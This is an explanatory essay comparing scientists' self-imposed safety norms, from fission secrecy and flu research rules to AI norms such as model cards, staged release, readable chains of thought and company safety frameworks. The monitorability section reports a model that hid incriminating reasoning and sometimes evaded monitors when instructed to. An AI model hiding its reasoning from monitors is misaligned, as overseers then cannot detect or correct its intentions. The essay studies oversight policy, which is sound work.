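The engineers lost their bidding ban in court. Two other norms ended without a lawsuit. Congress replaced the physicists' secrecy about fission with a law, and researchers gradually stopped using the cryptographers' agreement to let an intelligence agency read their papers before publication. Three later norms, on dangerous flu viruses, gene-edited babies and synthetic DNA, have survived in part, mostly where governments backed them. None of these last five norms met all six conditions for lasting.

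### Fission: one refusal was enough

Szilard began asking for secrecy in 1935, more than three years before anyone discovered fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in England, America and one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction he feared was unworkable. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had patented the idea.

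In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction was possible. When Leo Szilard asked for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

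The only other group doing a similar experiment was in Paris, under Frédéric Joliot. On 2 February Szilard wrote to him that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Fermi, who disliked secrecy but was willing to accept a majority decision, asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard and a friend, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This was clever because it protected the credit that physicists competed for. Two prominent British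 physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot refused in early April. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, attributes this to a letter in the *Physical Review* sent before all the Americans had joined. Weart gives a fuller explanation, based on the French group's papers and recollections. The French had read a mistaken news report that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their result. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought a bomb was many years away.

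Szilard wanted Columbia to stay silent anyway. He argued that Joliot would have to give in eventually, because the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide, thought secrecy was hopeless by then, and Columbia published. Later in April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. This estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

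### Why the second attempt worked

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America did not. Szilard withheld one of his own papers and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had the most to lose. Pegram changed his mind and asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon could be used in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

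In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that came close to revealing the route to plutonium. They had not noticed its connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him sensitive papers before printing them. His subcommittee read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was voluntary and says scientists cooperated fully.

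Much the same people had failed to agree a year earlier. By June 1940 the danger was much more vivid, because Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months before. The editors also gave Breit a single point through which nearly every American paper had to pass, and the foreign competitors who might have taken the credit were no longer publishing. Lawrence's letter suggests that the greater sense of danger mattered, but all three changes happened within about a year, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

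Withholding papers also gave information away. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible and pressed Moscow harder to act.

Breit's scheme never broke down, but it ran out of papers as physicists joined war projects, and from 1942 the army controlled information about the bomb. Newspapers remained under a voluntary code throughout the war, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private scientist produced it without government funding. As an example of the law's reach, the National Research Council's *A Brief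 History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) cites a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb based on public sources. The order lasted only until a newspaper published similar information.

### The cryptographers' voluntary review

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles behind modern encryption. The following July Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that such papers might break the law on arms exports. The institute went ahead with a conference that October, but Hellman presented his students' papers for them. Stanford's lawyer thought a long court case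 would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first tried to get a law restricting publication, but it had no chance in Congress, so he turned to a voluntary review. In 1980, at the NSA's request, an association of universities formed a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's own chief lawyer. The review was therefore only partly a practitioners' norm, although the academics shaped it by rejecting a compulsory version.

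Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the NSA's voluntary review of papers. The NSA invited authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It promptly returned each paper with any changes it wanted and explained them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. But neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result.

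By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The field was well suited to voluntary review because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject. Even so, George Davida, a computer scientist whose invention the government had briefly declared secret, wrote the study group's only dissent. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough might be published before it could respond.

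Inman later recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because people had found so many uses for cryptography. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the review was still in effect and that the NSA had asked for only a few changes. Both accounts could be true if the NSA never withdrew its invitation but researchers mostly ignored it. In that case, the norm had faded even though the procedure still existed.

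The review scheme faded mainly because the field grew. It depended on goodwill among a few dozen colleagues, so it was poorly suited to an industry whose customers wanted strong encryption. The danger also turned out to be smaller than the NSA had feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had been slow to adopt the new methods, and that in hindsight he would have wanted companies to have good encryption sooner. This looks a little like evidence-based relaxation, but nobody seems to have weighed the evidence and decided to end the review.

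The NSA also influenced the field by commenting on grant applications to the National Science Foundation and by persuading IBM to weaken a national encryption standard. In December 1980 the foundation gave Leonard Adleman a grant on condition that he submit for its review any results that might need to be classified, and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording in a grant for Ronald Rivest and negotiated a different version, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA voluntarily. A funder could have made review compulsory for many academics, but universities were willing to contest the terms.

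### Flu viruses and four changes of policy

In 2011 two research groups, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, caused alarm with studies of bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. That December the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish only the main conclusions. A month later leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). They extended the pause to a year, and in January 2013, 40 of them ended it with a letter supporting new work in countries that had dealt with the safety issues, as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported.

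The organisers of the recombinant DNA pause had used the time to draft rules that their funder could adopt. The flu researchers left the rules to governments. The American government issued its own a month after the pause ended, according to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, and it has changed its approach four times since:

- In 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.
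- In 2017 it allowed funding again, provided that a panel in the health department first weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest projects.
- In May 2024 it extended special review to more experiments, though to fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered.
- In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the 2024 policy.

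According to Reason (2025), critics have long argued that the first three of these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. NIH carried out the 2025 order by ending its support for such work in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and suspending that support everywhere else.

The replacement took almost fifteen months, and the White House released it on 28 July. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous, if the result could seriously harm society. A new independent body will review borderline projects before any agency funds them. Researchers must certify in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and each year the review body can audit up to a quarter of the certifications that it does not.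 If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

These sanctions are much stronger than those the flu researchers had in 2012, but the policy is not yet fully in operation. The government gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up review committees. Research that agencies have suspended stays suspended until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

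Coverage is the biggest remaining gap. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must also report risky work that it funds privately. The government only encourages other institutions to follow the policy, though it warns that they could lose the chance to receive future grants. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that they would need a new law to stop all such research.

The government has taken over this norm from researchers and now decides what it forbids. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to prepare for outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On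 Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The rules have changed repeatedly under three presidents, and the covid pandemic prompted the 2024 version, so they are not a good example of orderly revision. The new policy requires a review at least every four years, which could help if officials base their changes on evidence.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass on the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. American, British and Chinese academies had convened the meeting, which gave the statement scientific authority. But the organisers didn't explain how anyone would recognise broad agreement, and they had no way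 to punish a scientist who ignored them.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had worked in secret, and some scientists abroad who knew of his plans did not make them public. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

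The breach strengthened the norm in China. In the United States, the norm depends partly on a clause Congress has attached to the budget since 2015, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause blocks lawful trials only while Congress keeps renewing it.

Commercial interest has also grown. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans for research on editing embryos. In May of that year three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on using the technique in pregnancies. A fixed-length moratorium is easier to interpret than the 2015 statement, but it would still bind only people who accept it or are subject to a law that enforces it.

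### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In 2009 several large makers of synthetic DNA agreed on a protocol for screening customers and the sequences they order. This norm had commercial support, which was missing in the case of He's experiment. Loke found that big pharmaceutical companies pressed their suppliers to screen, and suggests they did so because the public and regulators watch them more closely. Maurer found the same mechanism in the tuna trade.

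But pressure from customers has limits. If one company refuses a suspicious order, the buyer can try another that doesn't screen orders and so avoids the cost of checking them. The US government's early guidance did not solve this problem because it was voluntary and weaker than the industry's own standards.

In 2024 the White House tried to use research funding instead. Under its plan, scientists with federal grants would have had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. This could have worked much like StarKist's demand for dolphin-safe tuna, with the government as the large customer. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the plan within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have gone further and required all American suppliers to screen orders.

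Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the EU. Such a law would reach companies that never joined the industry's agreement, which neither customers nor voluntary guidance has done.

### Which conditions were missing

The table separates the two attempts at fission secrecy, because they had such different results.

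| Norm | What became of it | Conditions it most clearly lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Collapsed within weeks | Visible hazard, full coverage, sanctions, backstop |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | The state took over | Backstop |
| Cryptography review | Faded as the field grew | Sanctions, and later full coverage |
| Flu researchers' pause | Researchers ended it, and the state took over | Full coverage, procedure for revision |
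| Heritable genome editing | Hardened in China after a breach | Full coverage, checkable compliance, sanctions |
| DNA synthesis screening | Survives among its members | Full coverage, backstop |

Incomplete coverage is the most common weakness. It also limited Texas's licence for software engineers, which didn't apply to company employees. Only the secrecy of 1940, among the norms in the table, had full coverage, largely because of a world war. That secrecy also suggests that a norm can last a year or two without a backstop if the people involved are frightened enough.

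The importance of sanctions is harder to judge. The flu researchers kept their pause for a year without formal penalties, as the biologists had kept theirs for seven months in 1974. Both groups expected the pause to be short. The cryptography review began as a two-year experiment but continued without an end date, and the 2015 statement on genome editing never had one. Voluntary restraint seems much easier to maintain when people expect to resume their work soon.

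A breach can strengthen a norm if people find out about it quickly. The Berkeley paper of June 1940 helped Breit win over the journal editors, and He Jiankui's announcement led to a criminal law. The rat insulin breach of 1977, which stayed secret for months, had no such effect.

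## What became of the norms AI researchers set for themselves?

AI researchers, like the biologists of 1974, began to write safety norms before any government required them. The five norms that attracted the most attention have fared very differently. Model cards, which describe a trained AI model and its limits, have become a legal duty for some companies. A conference's rule about impact statements lasted one year. The newest norm is that developers should keep a model's written reasoning readable, and it may fail even though many researchers at the leading companies support it.

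| Norm | Has it survived? | Does it bind the reluctant? | Has it changed conduct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | As a text | No | No clear case |
| Model cards, 2018 | Yes | Some developers, by law | Yes, in what companies disclose |
| Staged release, 2019 | On and off | No | Yes, when a company chooses it |
| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | Only as part of a checklist | Only authors at the conference | Little sign beyond the statements |
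| Readable reasoning, 2025 | So far | No, apart from reporting in the EU | Yes, in testing and disclosure |

### Principles that nobody could break

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought more than 100 researchers and thinkers to Asilomar to draw up the 23 principles. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed them, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

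The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover topics from research funding to superintelligence. Under the fifth principle, teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Under the twenty-second, AI that improves itself should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The principle doesn't specify any measures, so a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research can always claim that its measures are strict.

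California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2018, in a nonbinding resolution. It is hard to find a decision by an AI company that anyone attributes to them. The fifth principle asks AI developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Elon Musk signed it and now runs one of the competing companies. The signatures did not bring about that cooperation. In September 2026, nine years after the principles were published, the heads of the largest companies proposed something close to it when they called for cooperation on slowing down.

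Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, pointed out that only two of the principles dealt with transparency, one about AI that causes harm and the other about judicial decisions. Hibbard thought this much too narrow and wanted openness about the purpose and means of advanced systems. Transparency was a good guess about which norms could become binding, since governments have found it easier to require disclosure than cooperation.

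### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks.

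Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping academics from studying the model. The delay also depended on nobody else building a similar model, but in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the largest one, about three months before OpenAI released the original. One group outside the arrangement was enough to undermine it, as Joliot's was in 1939.

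OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the company released the larger versions partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse. This was fairly close to relaxing a norm based on evidence, because OpenAI looked for misuse before releasing each larger version. But it was judging its own product, and watching the smaller versions for a few months could not reveal much about the largest.

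OpenAI also hoped the field would agree on norms for responsible publication. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, published voluntary recommendations. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) went further and proposed a neutral board to decide who should get early access to a model. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Companies still mostly choose their own early testers.

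Staged release also fails if the model leaks. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model 12 days later.

Restricted release returned in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They could use it to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar, so this delay had a clearer purpose than GPT-2's. The danger was also better documented. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

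OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, in September, but The Stack reported that all paying subscribers would get it within days. Staged release has therefore survived as a voluntary practice. Each company decides how long to limit access and which partners to include, and no one can make its competitors wait.

### A year of impact statements

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, was in a better position to enforce its 2020 rule on impact statements, because researchers need to publish there to advance their careers. The statements had to cover both good and bad effects, but they didn't count towards the page limit, so writing one took only time. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that there was little official guidance and that authors were unsure how their statements would be assessed.

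That study examined 300 statements. Authors discussed privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, and differed in how specific and how certain they were. Some suggested ways to reduce the harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) gathered all 1,898 statements from that year so researchers could compare them by subject, country and type of employer. Both studies show what authors were willing to write, but not whether anyone redesigned or dropped a project because of it. When authors add a statement to a finished paper, it is already late to change the project.

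In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that covers harmful effects on society alongside matters such as reproducibility. This looks more like erosion than evidence-based relaxation, because nobody had found that the research was less dangerous than people thought. But reviewers can process a checklist more easily, and the statements had not clearly achieved much, so loosening the rule may have done little harm.

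### Why the gatekeepers lost their hold

NeurIPS can reject a paper, but it can't delay a product. This limit mattered less when researchers introduced most new methods at conferences. AI companies now announce their leading models on their own websites and, within the law, choose how much to publish about them.

Funders have also lost the leverage that NIH had over biologists. Stanford University's AI Index of 2025 found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Companies can buy far more computing power than an academic grant can pay for, so a grant condition would not bind most of the people who build the most capable systems.

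Employers now have the most power over AI researchers. An employer can make hundreds of people follow a safety norm overnight, but the norm would also restrain the employer. The BART engineers had the same problem. AI researchers are harder to replace than those engineers were, which gives them some influence inside a company, but they can't commit the company to anything. When researchers from several rival companies published a joint paper in 2025, they had to add that they spoke for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

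### Model cards, from two pages to a legal duty

Model cards also began outside company policy, although several of the researchers who proposed them, including Margaret Mitchell, worked at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) suggested that every trained model come with a short standard document, so that buyers, regulators and other developers could compare models. The document would have nine sections, from intended use to ethical considerations. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), the card was supposed to take a page or two.

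The proposal was mainly about fairness. Developers would report a model's performance separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. One of the two sample cards described a smile detector. Such a system might work well on average but badly for older women, for example, and a single accuracy figure would not show this.

Model cards took little effort to write and benefited developers. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, built a tool for writing them and published a guide. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation, which matter more for safety.

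AI companies expanded the model card into the system card, which also covers the safeguards around a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 175 pages long and includes interviews with the model about its own circumstances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log, and six days after publication OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. These documents can include information that is bad for marketing. But companies could skip them while they were voluntary. OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025 without its own card, and critics could complain but could not force the company to publish one.

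Legislators then made some of this compulsory. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) had already matched the contents of model cards to the documentation duties in the EU's draft AI Act. The EU now requires developers to document general-purpose models, and California requires companies to publish a report with each new frontier model, which they may include in the model's system card. Model cards therefore come closest to passing all three tests of durability. Google also kept publishing them after it dismissed Mitchell, one of their creators, in 2021.

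The duty to publish became firmer, but it left out much of the document's original purpose. Companies still run some tests for bias, but comparing performance between groups is no longer the document's purpose. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes recasting the ethics section in terms of trustworthiness and risk management, and it reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Part of this change is justified because a general-purpose model has no single task on which to compare groups, and its most serious dangers may be unrelated to bias.

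The loss of comparability is harder to defend. A buyer could compare ten two-page cards with the same headings in an afternoon, but not ten system cards, each of which reports tests that the company chose. The laws mostly cover developers of large or general-purpose models, so the developer of a specialised model that screens job applicants might still write a poor card or none, unless another rule applies. As with the boiler code, governments made compulsory what leading companies were already doing, but developers only have to report test results, not pass a test as boilers must.

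### Keeping the reasoning readable

Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. A second AI system, called a monitor, can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves only forward through a series of layers as the model produces each word or part of a word. To carry out a long series of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so it can't keep all its reasoning hidden on a hard enough task. People can normally read what it writes.

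"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" was unusual because its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as well as for independent groups and the British government. It warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good might teach it to hide its real reasons, and new designs might let it reason without words. The paper asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

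The paper didn't ask for a firm commitment, because training the reasoning directly might turn out to make models much safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, endorsed the norm with a similar exception. A company can therefore follow all three recommendations and still release a model that is harder to monitor.

Developers acted on the first two fairly quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed easy-to-run measures of how readable and complete a model's reasoning is. OpenAI built a larger set of tests, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In March 2026, OpenAI was still reassured by its finding that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*).

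Companies also broke the norm by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the independent safety group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8 per cent of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, though it saw no clear harm. Redwood reviewed OpenAI's evidence and said that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. Both companies treated these incidents as failures. Like the American explanations about land mines, this is evidence that they accept the norm. But Redwood can only embarrass a company, which does little to prevent mistakes that nobody notices.

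The first serious test came with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, citing other tests in which Astra behaved better than the earlier model. The third recommendation is only that companies weigh monitorability against other factors, so it allows such a release.

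Around the same time, journalists reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model processes the same text several times before writing anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Within hours, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Some critics were relieved. Peer pressure had at least made a company explain itself, although outsiders could not check the explanation.

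If OpenAI had knowingly made Astra harder to monitor to improve its performance, that would be erosion. OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability mainly to the model's greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a detailed commentary on the release, doubts that greater intelligence can explain such a large drop. Later OpenAI research, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), leaves room for several causes. It found that better initial training and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down, while later training and data generated by other models can give them more control over what they write. It expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

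If that is right, the norm could fade without anyone breaking it, because developers could leave the reasoning alone and still be unable to rely on it. The cryptographers' review is the closest precedent, since it also depended on conditions that progress in the field removed. There is also evidence from outside OpenAI. On 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

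Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not think the norm is worth defending, arguing that readable reasoning is too fragile to build a safety strategy on. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Shavit has the better argument for now, but Achiam is right that companies could come to depend on a method that is getting worse.

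Some of the damage may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its answer. This improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. Nobody has yet shown that it would work on a model like Astra. The method also trains the reasoning directly, which a strict version of the norm would have forbidden, so the 2025 paper may have been right not to call for a strict version.

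But a flexible norm is hard to enforce. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" but has not defined the limit, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wanted companies to commit jointly never to train a leading model that people can't monitor. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. The norm has begun to become more formal in the EU. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice turns the disclosure the 2025 paper asked for into a filing to the European AI Office. Officials there can learn that a model has become harder to monitor, but the industry has not agreed on how much loss of monitorability is acceptable.

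## Have AI companies' safety frameworks become law or been weakened?

Both have happened. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have passed or begun to apply laws that require the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks, which companies used to write voluntarily. In the same period, several companies weakened their frameworks. Anthropic made the most conspicuous change by dropping a commitment to stop work on a model if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable.

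### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework sets out which AI abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the time, models could do little more than chat, and the company wanted rules for dangers that did not yet exist but might appear quickly. It therefore made conditional promises, which it calls "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

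Biological weapons are the best-developed example. Anthropic described a level of skill at which a model could help people with modest resources make such a weapon, and tested its models for it. If a model reached that level, the company had to move from its ordinary safeguards, AI Safety Level 2, to a stricter set called Level 3. Level 3 includes classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. If Level 3 wasn't ready in time, Anthropic had to pause.

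Anthropic first applied Level 3 in May 2025, and credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it is believable because the policy made the safeguards a condition of launching a model. Anthropic left Levels 4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about future models.

Other companies soon copied the idea. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. In early 2026, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counted twelve companies with frameworks, so at least four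 of the 16 had apparently not published one.

### How frameworks became compulsory

California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a different safety bill, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

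New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Illinois now has a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and a Code of Practice describes how they can do so.

| | California | New York | European Union |
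| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Send it to the European AI Office, if the company has signed the Code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
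| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Liu (2026), in *Slamming on the Brakes*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in a million dollars about every 20 minutes. A European fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue could reach about $800 million, which is enough to affect a decision about whether to finish a set of tests.

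The Code's requirements also go further. A company that signs must set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. But the company chooses the limit, and signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, although it must still obey the Act.

### Can a company rewrite the rule it has to follow?

An obvious objection to SB 53 is that it requires a company to follow a framework that the company itself wrote and can change. South Carolina's boiler law also accepts whatever a private body, ASME, puts in its latest code. But ASME's committees include insurers and rival manufacturers, and no single boiler maker is supposed to be able to rewrite the code.

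The law does put some limits on this. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also must not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework, so it can no longer publish a policy and quietly ignore it, as it could in 2024. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. The American Enterprise Institute's report defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

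Events since January 2026 nevertheless support much of the objection. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each written a second document for legal purposes. Anthropic's is its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers the parts of its approach relevant to SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

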